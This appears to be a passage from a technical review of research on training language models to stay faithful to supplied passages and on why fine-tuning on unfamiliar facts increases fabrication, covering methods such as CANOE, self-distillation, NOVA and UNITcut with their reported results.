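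Ju and colleagues report that all 200 audited examples passed, but the audit was automatic, covered only the SQuAD half and tested simple properties such as whether the new name was present. They have not yet trained a model on the data. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision.

Goyal and colleagues trained models on an older set of swapped passages. Adding swapped passages equal to 10% of Alpaca made the model follow altered biographies much more often, but didn't help with altered sayings, and accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 76% to 62%. Adding swapped passages equal to 1% of Tülu neither helped nor hurt much.

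The SQuAD result is odd if the swaps taught the model to follow its passage, because the passage always contains the right answer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the swaps discourage answers that agree with known facts. A model that learned to avoid the familiar answer would do well on altered biographies and badly on SQuAD. Training on both the original and altered versions of each passage should prevent this, since the model could get both answers right only by reading the passage. Faithfulness-QA includes the original passages and answers, so a curator could easily build such pairs.

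### Checking synthetic answers by rule

CANOE, a method from Si, Zhao and colleagues, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, has a language model write whole passages instead of swapping words in existing ones. It starts from Wikidata, an open database that stores facts as triples such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o turns triples into a passage and a question, and the last item of the triple is the answer. The 10,000 training examples are of four kinds:

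- The passage states the answer directly.
- The answer requires a chain of two to four facts from the passage.
- The prompt mixes passages from up to three examples in random order, and the model has to find the relevant one.
- The passage is counterfactual, because the program replaced the true answer with a similar false one before GPT-4o wrote the text.

Since the correct answer is a known name, a program can check a response by comparing strings, with no judge or annotator. But if GPT-4o left the fact out of the passage, the program would reward an answer that the passage doesn't support.

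The training method, Dual-GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes several responses, each with some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. A response earns one point if the short answer matches exactly and one if the format is right. For the last point, the program gives the model the long answer in place of the passage and checks whether the model can still produce the correct short answer. Training then compares each response with the others in its group. If r_i is a response's total, its advantage is

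A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

With totals of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the first two responses more likely and the other two less likely. If every response scores 3, all the advantages are zero. A question that the model always answers correctly therefore stops affecting training, whereas SFT can keep raising the probability of the gold answer.

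The long-answer test matters because a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and rewarded only for short answers that matched exactly, summarised an article about a struggling comedy club as "Comedy clubs." The test is still loose, since a long answer that includes the right fact and several invented ones could pass.

The table gives selected results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers. For news summaries, the figure is the percentage of summaries in which MiniCheck, the small checker described earlier, found no unsupported statement.

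| Model | Counterfactual passages (ConFiQA) | Counterfactual multiple choice (FaithEval) | Questions with real search results (FollowRAG) | News summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 |
| The same, after SFT on CANOE's data | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 |
| The same, after CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

Across all 11 tasks, CANOE raised the average from 57.4 to 73.6, above GPT-4o (65.3) and o1 (66.6). Its lead comes mostly from tasks with false passages. GPT-4o was better with real search results and on all three long-answer tasks. Under exact matching, CANOE's average gain is a larger 22.6 points, but part of the gain comes from learning to answer in a few words. On one set of true passages, exact matches rose by 71 points, while answers containing the right name rose by only 26.

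Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on CANOE's 10,000 examples more than halved accuracy with real search results. The data alone therefore doesn't explain CANOE's success, and a curator who copied only the examples might make a model worse.

When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual examples with factual ones, average accuracy on short-answer tasks fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. The untrained model scored 51.9%, so about three-quarters of the gain from training didn't depend on counterfactual examples.

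*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), by a different group, retested CANOE. With Llama 3.1 8B, CANOE raised exact matches on ConFiQA's simplest questions from 49.0% to 77.7%, but on FaithEval only from 53.1% to 56.3%. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the FaithEval figure from 23.8% to 60.2%. The benefit seems real but varies with the model and the kind of conflict.

### Does this train models to repeat false documents?

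A model rewarded for answering that David Soul was born in Amritsar may learn to repeat whatever it reads. On FaithEval, CANOE's model gave the false passage's answer 74.6% of the time. That is the right behaviour for a program that extracts what a document says. Some current models make the opposite error, refusing to report a claim that conflicts with their own answer or stating its reverse. But repeating false passages is dangerous for an assistant that answers health questions from web pages.

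Si and colleagues tested recall after training by asking FaithEval's questions with no passage. CANOE models answered about as accurately as models without that training, so the training hadn't erased the facts. But this test doesn't measure credulity, because a model can recall a fact and still repeat a document that contradicts it. Lee and colleagues found that models trained with supplied text store and use less knowledge of their own, so models trained by a different method might fail even the recall test.

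Another response is to add ordinary data, though the evidence for this is mixed. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that training Vicuna-7B on source-dependent data made it more faithful but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%, so some ordinary data seems necessary. But when swaps were added to Alpaca, SQuAD accuracy fell even though most of the data was ordinary. CANOE's mixture of true and false passages did better, raising accuracy on the set of true passages from 59.3% to 84.9%. This shows that the model can use true passages as well as false ones, but not that it can tell them apart.

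*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a more demanding target from earlier work, "situated faithfulness", in which the model trusts the supplied text only when that is warranted. Training for it would require passages of varying reliability, with clues that a model could use to judge them. A random swap provides such clues only by accident.

The remaining option is for the gold answer to attribute the claim, as in "According to the passage, Soul was born in Amritsar", which reports the claim without endorsing it. CANOE's reported experiments don't compare attributed answers with plain ones, so they can't show whether attribution makes the model less credulous. CANOE's format would make the comparison easy, because the attribution could go in the long answer while the program still checked the short one.

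## Why can correct training answers increase fabrication?

When a prompt includes no source, a model has to answer from memory. Fine-tuning it on enough correct answers that the base model doesn't know can make it answer other questions falsely, including some it answered correctly before. For example, a training question might ask where Benedict is located, with the gold answer "Hubbard County", which is correct but unknown to the base model. A fact-checker would keep this example because the answer is true. Researchers mostly agree that the effect occurs but disagree about its cause, which determines whether curators have to delete such examples or can train on them more safely.

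### Sorting facts by how well the model recalls them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the controlled experiment that later work builds on. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions generated from Wikidata. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four solved questions of the same kind. From each prompt they took 16 random samples and one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. They then sorted the questions by the model's 170 answers to each one.

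| Category | Test | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
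| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

An answer had to match the gold answer exactly, so the procedure can mislabel a correct paraphrase. In a check of 100 answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong.

### Harmless at first, harmful later

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples that differed in their share of Unknown facts. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so the model could answer the test questions correctly only by using facts it already had. They measured test accuracy at the point where the model scored highest on a separate set of questions, usually after 5–10 passes through the training data, and again after 50 passes.

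At the early point, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference. The model had learned most of the known examples by then but few of the Unknown ones, which had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the sets with Unknown examples did worse than the same sets without them. If k and u are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set, its test accuracy in percent is roughly

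36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Learning all the Unknown examples in a half-Unknown training set should therefore lower accuracy by about four points. On such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Training sets drawn from a single category show the effect more starkly.

| Training examples | All test questions, early | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, after 50 passes |
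|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes over true but Unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Training only on HighlyKnown facts wasn't optimal either. Early in training, the model trained on MaybeKnown examples answered 69.9% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the one trained on HighlyKnown examples, and it was almost as accurate on HighlyKnown questions.

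In another variant, Gekhman and colleagues kept the Unknown questions but changed their gold answers to "I don't know". With half of the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early point and 55.6% after 50 passes. It got 61.8% of the questions it answered right both times, so the late decline in accuracy disappeared. At the early point, relabelling reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but it also reduced right answers from 43% to about 36%.

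These results come from one model giving answers of a few words. Fifty passes is also far more than usual, but Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found severe damage after three passes. They invented people with birth years, death years, universities and degree subjects, and taught some of these facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B in advance so that they knew which facts were new to it. When all the fine-tuning examples of one type, such as degree subjects, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half on average.

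### Does the model learn to guess?

One possibility is that a model trained on unknown facts simply learns to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this idea into a testable claim. If a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. The best blind guess is the distribution

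P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the gold answer or reward attached to example i, and L is the training loss. P_unf is the same for every question. In SFT it is just the mixture of gold answers among the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. In one training set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. The models trained on each set tended to pick the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

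Another experiment used "I don't know" labels on trivia questions. When the labels were on unfamiliar examples, the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of labels were on random examples, it abstained about equally often on all questions. Abstention labels would therefore lose most of their benefit if a curator added them without testing what the model knows.

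Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but learned to abstain when abstaining earned 0.

The same problem can affect the data for a reward model, which learns to score answers. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on responses from GPT-3.5 overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects, while one trained on responses from Llama 2 itself did not. Llama 2 tends to get unfamiliar subjects wrong, so its answers about them mostly had low scores in the training data. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were correct, compared with 53% with the first and 47% after SFT alone. The gain may be inflated because FActScore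 was used both to score the training data and to measure these results.

All of these experiments concern how a model responds to questions it couldn't answer in the first place. They don't explain why the model that Gekhman and colleagues trained lost facts it had reliably recalled.

### Full storage or interference?

A habit of guessing could explain the lost facts if it spread to familiar questions. The damage should then depend on how many unknown facts the model learns, regardless of their subject. The model may instead have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. A third possibility is that the model represents similar things in overlapping ways, so that storing a fact about one interferes with stored facts about the others. This interference should do the most damage to facts about things similar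 to those in the new facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to distinguish between these explanations. They first reproduced the original effect by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two larger models, accuracy fell to about 85% with the Unknown facts and was 95–97% without them.

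They then invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. Some places had names recombined from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. A million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by about 4. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes barely changed these figures, so the loss depended mainly on how much the invented places resembled real ones.

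Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities (1 means identical in direction).

| Invented names, 10,000 facts each | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
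| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against limited capacity, since the model learned a million new facts with little loss. They are weaker evidence against learned guessing, because a question about Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like a question about Milan. A model could learn to guess only when it sees an identifier, and the habit would spread more easily from names that look real. The wrong answers might help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is guessing, it should give the same mixture of wrong countries for every city, whereas if new facts are interfering with old ones, it should assign Milan to the countries of the invented places it most resembles.

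Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each place has a vector k, and each country y has a vector u_y. A training step on the new fact "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country y for Milan by

η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. If it is large, the step raises the score of Greece for Milan too, and enough such steps can lift a wrong country above Italy. Over many new facts, the disturbance grows with the square root of the summed squared overlaps, so the number of facts and their similarity both matter.

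This formula is only a rough guide. With an average similarity of 0.45, the summed squared overlaps are at least 200,000 for a million identifiers, but can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 names. By the formula, the identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they did less. Much of the 0.45 is probably similarity that all the model's representations share. The formula also treats the vectors k as fixed, but the representations of real places drifted, about twice as far when the model learned name-like places as when it learned identifiers.

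### Learning new facts by self-distillation

If interference is the cause, a developer may be able to limit the disturbance and still teach the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one:

1. Fine-tune the base model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the result as the "teacher".
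3. Continue training the model, now the "student", on known and unknown facts together, with the usual SFT loss on the gold answers.
4. At each answer token, compare the student's probabilities for all possible tokens with the teacher's, and add a penalty for the difference.
5. Update the student and leave the teacher unchanged.

The total loss is

L = L_SFT + λτ² KL(softmax(z_T/τ) ‖ softmax(z_S/τ)),

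with the second term averaged over the answer tokens. Here z_T and z_S are the raw scores that the teacher and the student give to each token, and KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments. The temperature τ is 0.5, which makes the penalty concentrate on the most probable tokens.

Suppose the teacher places Bergadena in Italy with a probability of 40%, in Spain with 30%, in Greece with 10% and elsewhere with 20%. The gold answer is Greece, and ordinary SFT pushes its probability towards 100%. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the total loss for this example is lowest at 55% for Greece, 20% for Italy, 15% for Spain and 10% for the rest. Greece is now the most likely answer, so the student has learned the fact, but the probabilities of the other countries keep the same proportions relative to one another. The student's answers about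 Milan and about places like Bergadena therefore change less than under ordinary SFT.

The table compares self-distillation with several ways of restricting changes to the model's weights, each at its best setting. The attention-only row is explained below.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
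| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| The same, weighted by each weight's estimated importance (EWC) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Small added matrices instead of full updates (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

In the experiment with invented places, applying the penalty to just the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The protection seems to come from preserving the order of the plausible alternatives, as in the Bergadena example.

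### Freezing part of the model

When the new facts aren't needed, a developer can stop the model from learning them. A language model's layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward networks, which earlier research links to storing facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward networks and trained only the attention. The model still learned to answer in the right format, but it learned only 1% of the Unknown facts and forgot very little. When they trained only the feed-forward networks, the model learned and forgot about as much as under standard SFT. Partial freezing gave results in between, so freezing seems to work by keeping the model from learning new facts.

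According to an appendix on the larger models, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and only training a single component of the block does. This conflicts with the paper's measurements on the small model, so developers should test both options on the model they plan to train.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction data set from the previous section. Accuracy on held-out known facts began at about 82% and ended at 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the gap between standard SFT and self-distillation is 13 answers. Response quality, judged on 200 instructions, was about the same for those two methods and slightly lower for attention-only training.

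### Can the explanations all be partly right?

| Finding | Learned guessing | Limited capacity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on unfamiliar questions follow the answers to unfamiliar training questions | Predicted | Not explained | Not explained |
| Known facts disappear as the model learns new ones | Possible if the habit spreads | Predicted | Predicted |
| Kinds of question absent from training suffer too, but less | Predicted | Even damage expected | Possible if the names overlap |
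| A million facts about identifiers do little damage | Possible if guessing is tied to identifiers | Contradicted | Predicted |

Guessing and interference can both contribute, because the experiments measure different errors. Gekhman and colleagues counted correct answers. Learning to guess on unfamiliar questions would not have lowered a model's score, since it would have got those questions wrong anyway. Guessing could therefore begin early in training without affecting their results, while the later decline reflects lost facts, which interference explains better. Relabelling with "I don't know" addresses both problems, because the model has no new fact to store and learns to abstain instead of guessing.

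The third row of the table covers kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues kept out of training, such as who founded an organisation. Accuracy on these fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in training. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had learned to guess, but weaker interference between less similar names would produce much the same result.

Dang and colleagues also found that a small number of new facts did much more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type. This fits guessing better than interference alone, which doesn't obviously predict it. If all the training facts about people's degree subjects are new to the model, it could learn to guess whenever a question asks for a degree subject. New facts also made the model pay less attention to the person's name in the question, which could contribute to either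 guessing or interference.

### Is filtering the only remedy?

Deleting unknown facts from the training data deals with both guessing and interference, but the model doesn't learn those facts and can become worse at recalling ones it knows weakly. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from about 16% to 4–5%, whereas it stayed near 14% when the mixture included Unknown facts. A curator who filters should therefore keep the facts that the model recalls only some of the time.

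The composition and order of the data also matter. Results from Dang and colleagues suggest keeping some known examples of every type. They also reduced the damage by adding a small amount of known data near the end of training. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B in stages, first fine-tuning it on MaybeKnown facts and then retesting it. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts and 3% of the Unknown ones had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although the training data contained none of them. Some of this movement was chance, because the labels vary from test to test. The second stage adds the facts that have become MaybeKnown and repeats some HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting.

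If interference is the main cause of lost facts, a curator who wants the new facts can keep them and ask for self-distillation. The overlap results also suggest that new facts about ordinary people and places are riskier than facts about product codes, though the evidence comes from invented places. Nearly all of these experiments use answers of a few words, whereas a long gold answer mixes known and unknown claims. Becker and colleagues varied that mixture in instruction data.

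Self-distillation on the new answers may not protect the rest of a model's behaviour. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three models that could already follow instructions. Standard SFT lowered their scores on five general benchmarks by 28.1 points on average, and the median response to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, closer to the length of the training answers. With a penalty similar to the one in self-distillation, applied to the new answers, scores still fell by 20.6 points. Applying the penalty instead to the models' own earlier answers to general instructions reduced the fall to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts just as well.

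## How are examples selected by what the model already knows?

Filtering out unknown facts requires labeling every answer in a data set by whether the model knows it. Gekhman and colleagues sorted trivia questions by comparing 170 of the model's short answers to each question with the gold answer, but exact matching doesn't work when the gold answer runs to several paragraphs. Curators therefore rely on indirect signs of knowledge. One is consistency. If a model answers a question ten times and gives much the same answer each time, it probably isn't guessing. Another is confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the words of the gold answer.

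### Sampling ten answers

In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use consistency in NOVA, a method that ranks whole examples and keeps the top few percent.

1. The base model writes ten answers to the prompt, with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.7). A few solved examples in the prompt help it to answer coherently.
2. For each answer, a program records the model's internal representation of the last token, a vector with d dimensions. It treats the ten vectors as draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ and computes the differential entropy, H = ½ log((2πe)^d det Σ). The more the answers differ in meaning, the higher H should be.
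3. An entailment classifier compares the ten answers in pairs and puts answers that entail each other into the same cluster.
4. The classifier compares the gold answer with each of the ten. The gold answer joins the cluster in which it matches the largest share of the answers. The match score m is that cluster's size divided by ten.
5. The familiarity score is m/H.
6. A separate model scores the example's quality, and the final rank is the average of the familiarity rank and the quality rank.

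Suppose a prompt asks when a ferry service began. Seven of the ten sampled answers are 1951, two are 1953 and one is 1948. If the gold answer is 1951, it matches seven of the ten, so m is 0.7. If the gold answer is 1953, m is 0.2, but H is the same because the samples haven't changed.

Two classifier errors can make the rule choose the wrong cluster. The classifier might miss one of the seven matches, perhaps because that answer is wordier, and wrongly match the gold answer to the lone 1948. The gold answer then matches six-sevenths of the large cluster and all of the small one, so the rule assigns it to the small one and m drops to 0.1. Choosing the cluster with the most matches would avoid this.

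The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Each example needs 90 classifier calls to compare the samples with one another in both directions and 20 to compare them with the gold answer. For the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, that comes to about 5.7 million calls, on top of 520,000 generated answers.

### Problems with the entropy formula

The logarithm of a determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ. The entropy should therefore simplify to

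H = ½ Σᵢ log λᵢ + (d/2)(log 2π + 1).

The paper leaves the logarithm out of the first term, printing it as ½ Σᵢ λᵢ. As the ten answers become identical, the printed version approaches a constant, whereas the correct one falls without limit. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which earlier used the same kind of entropy to detect hallucinations, includes the logarithm.

Ten vectors can vary in at most nine directions around their mean. In LLaMA-3-8B, the model in the main experiments, each vector has 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all the eigenvalues are zero and the logarithm of the determinant is undefined. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding 0.001 to every eigenvalue, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, does the same in its version of the score.

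Differential entropy can also be negative, unlike the entropy of a coin toss. In one dimension, this happens whenever the standard deviation is below about 0.24. Dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking by match score:

| Match score m | Entropy H | Familiarity m/H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | −2 | −0.35 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −0.10 |

In the lower half of the table, the example with two matching answers ranks above the one with seven. With 4,096 dimensions and 0.001 added to each eigenvalue, the corrected formula would give an H of around −8,000 for almost every example, and NOVA would favour gold answers that match none of the samples. It actually ranks very familiar examples highest, so the experiments' code must compute something else. Anyone reimplementing the method would do better to rank examples by m and H separately and average the ranks, as NOVA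 already does with quality.

### Familiarity against quality

Si and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on all of Alpaca and on 5% subsets chosen by different methods. Three of the methods select for general quality. IFD selects instructions that are hard to follow, CaR selects for both quality and variety, and Nuggets selects examples that help a model with other tasks when included in its prompt.

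| Training data | Biographies (FActScore) | LongFact | Questions with search results | Instruction following (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.4 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 51.9 |
| 5% chosen by IFD | 48.1 | 83.9 | 41.4 | 60.1 |
| 5% chosen by CaR | 47.9 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 56.6 |
| 5% chosen by Nuggets | 48.2 | 84.9 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
| 5% chosen by NOVA | 50.3 | 87.6 | 44.8 | 60.5 |

NOVA did best in every column, but on biographies the quality-based methods achieved about 70% of its gain without testing the model's knowledge. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 5% of the data, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on less data. NOVA's advantage is clearer on LongFact, where the other methods barely did better than training on the full data set.

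The gain on questions with search results is harder to interpret. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it one, half or zero points, so the score measures correctness rather than whether the passages support every claim. This score also rose as the subset grew, reaching 48.4 with 15% of the data, while the biography score fell to 45.9. A model that can read the answer in a passage depends less on its memory, which may be why adding less familiar examples did not lower this score.

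Percentages also don't show how much each model writes. After training on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, which has the same prompts with answers by GPT-4, the Nuggets model stated 42.3 facts per biography and the NOVA model 33.8. Multiplying by their accuracy gives roughly 20 correct facts and 22 wrong ones for Nuggets, and 17 of each for NOVA. Training on the full data set gave about 13 correct and 19 wrong. NOVA therefore produced more correct facts and fewer wrong ones than the full data set, but about three fewer correct facts and five fewer wrong ones than Nuggets.

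### Why familiarity alone isn't enough

An experiment on Alpaca-GPT4 separates the two halves of NOVA's ranking.

| Training data | Biographies (FActScore) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Familiarity accounts for nearly all the gain in accuracy, but selecting by it alone badly damages instruction following. The highest-ranked example in Alpaca is a request for the opposite of "assured", with the gold answer "Doubtful". The lowest-ranked is a request for five songs for a summer night's party. A model can know hundreds of suitable songs and still give a different list each time, so an open-ended task can be scored as unfamiliar even when the model knows the subject well. Selecting by familiarity therefore fills the training set with simple questions that have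 one short answer, leaving few harder examples for the model to learn from.

The quality model was trained on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised, and it estimates quality from how much editing an example would need. Adding it restores the instruction-following score but lowers the biography score by about five points. The top example in the combined ranking is a request for a small Python dictionary in JSON format, which is more complex than finding an antonym but still has essentially one right answer.

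In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do almost the opposite of NOVA. They sample five answers to each instruction and keep the instructions whose answers differ most, on the theory that these reveal the limits of the model's ability. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4 and tested it on reasoning, knowledge and code. Training on the examples with the most varied answers gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 46.1 for a random selection and 37.9 for the examples with the least varied answers.

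The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Neither paper tries its selection method on the other's main tests. Li and colleagues also use a higher temperature and don't check whether the samples agree with the gold answer. But a curator who selects for consistent answers should expect to lose examples that are useful for reasoning and code. Applying the familiarity test only to prompts that ask for facts could limit the loss.

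### Confidence in single claims

NOVA keeps or drops whole examples, which is wasteful when a long answer has only one unfamiliar claim. UNITcut removes individual claims instead. It uses claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues developed to find errors in a model's own writing (*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024).

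A model can give a word a low probability for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Her father was a doctor". After "Her father was a", the model gives "doctor" a probability of 30%, "physician" 10%, "lawyer" 15%, "farmer" 5% and "native" 40%. "Physician" means the same as "doctor", and "native" would begin a claim about where he came from, so only the 20% on "lawyer" and "farmer" reflects doubt about his job.

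CCP tries to isolate that doubt. An entailment classifier compares the sentence so far with versions that end in each alternative word. For a word xⱼ,

CCP(xⱼ) = (probability of alternatives that entail the original) / (probability of alternatives that entail or contradict it).

The original word counts among the alternatives that entail it. In the example, CCP is 40/60, or 67%, compared with a raw probability of 30%. Function words such as "the" always get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a claim C is

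U(C) = 1 − Πⱼ CCP(xⱼ),

where the product runs over the words of the claim.

### Cutting the uncertain claims

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies CCP to gold answers written by people. Its method, UNITcut, splits each answer into atomic claims, scores them with the model about to be trained, and labels a claim uncertain if its score is above the data set's 75th percentile. GPT-4o then writes a new answer using only the other claims. If every claim is uncertain, the new answer is an apology, and if none is, the original answer is kept.

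The threshold is relative, so UNITcut labels a quarter of the claims uncertain no matter how much the model knows. Wu and colleagues list negative scores, which suggests that their program reports minus the product instead of 1 minus the product. If so, the threshold for their LFRQA data set is a product of only about 0.0025, and a claim could count as "certain" there even if the model was very unsure of it. The threshold for their LIMA data set is about 0.037, so UNITcut could keep a claim in one set and cut the same claim from the other.

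LFRQA contains 14,016 long answers to questions in seven domains, including finance and biomedicine. LIMA is a general collection of 1,022 examples, of which 171 are purely requests for information and therefore suitable for CCP. The table compares models trained for three epochs on the original answers and on the answers from UNITcut. Accuracy is the percentage of claims that a fact-checker accepted. The second test uses people, places and things without a Wikipedia page. Informativeness is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to those of a model trained on LIMA, with ties counting half.

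| Model and data | Accuracy, biographies | Accuracy, no Wikipedia page | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, no Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 73.8 → 88.9 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sets | 46.8 → 64.3 | 73.0 → 86.1 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 80.6 → 83.1 | 47.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
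| Qwen2.5 14B, both sets | 44.6 → 49.9 | 79.8 → 83.0 | 36.3 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

Wu and colleagues also ran the comparison with smaller shares of LFRQA. Accuracy rose in all 32 comparisons. Informativeness fell in all 16 with Llama but rose in 11 of the 16 with Qwen, so accuracy can improve without a loss of detail. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore correctness when judging informativeness, so invented details counted in a model's favour. Some of Llama's drop in informativeness may therefore come from inventing fewer details, which wouldn't hurt the reader.

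It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from removing unfamiliar claims, rather than from GPT-4o's rewriting or from shorter answers. LFRQA answers have 8.6 claims on average, so if the uncertain claims were spread at random, only about 8% of answers would have none. GPT-4o therefore probably rewrote most of the data. Two further runs would help separate the causes. In the first, GPT-4o would rewrite every answer and keep all its claims. In the second, it would leave out a random quarter of them. If the second run did nearly as well as UNITcut, shorter answers would be the main explanation.

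### What these scores mistake for knowledge

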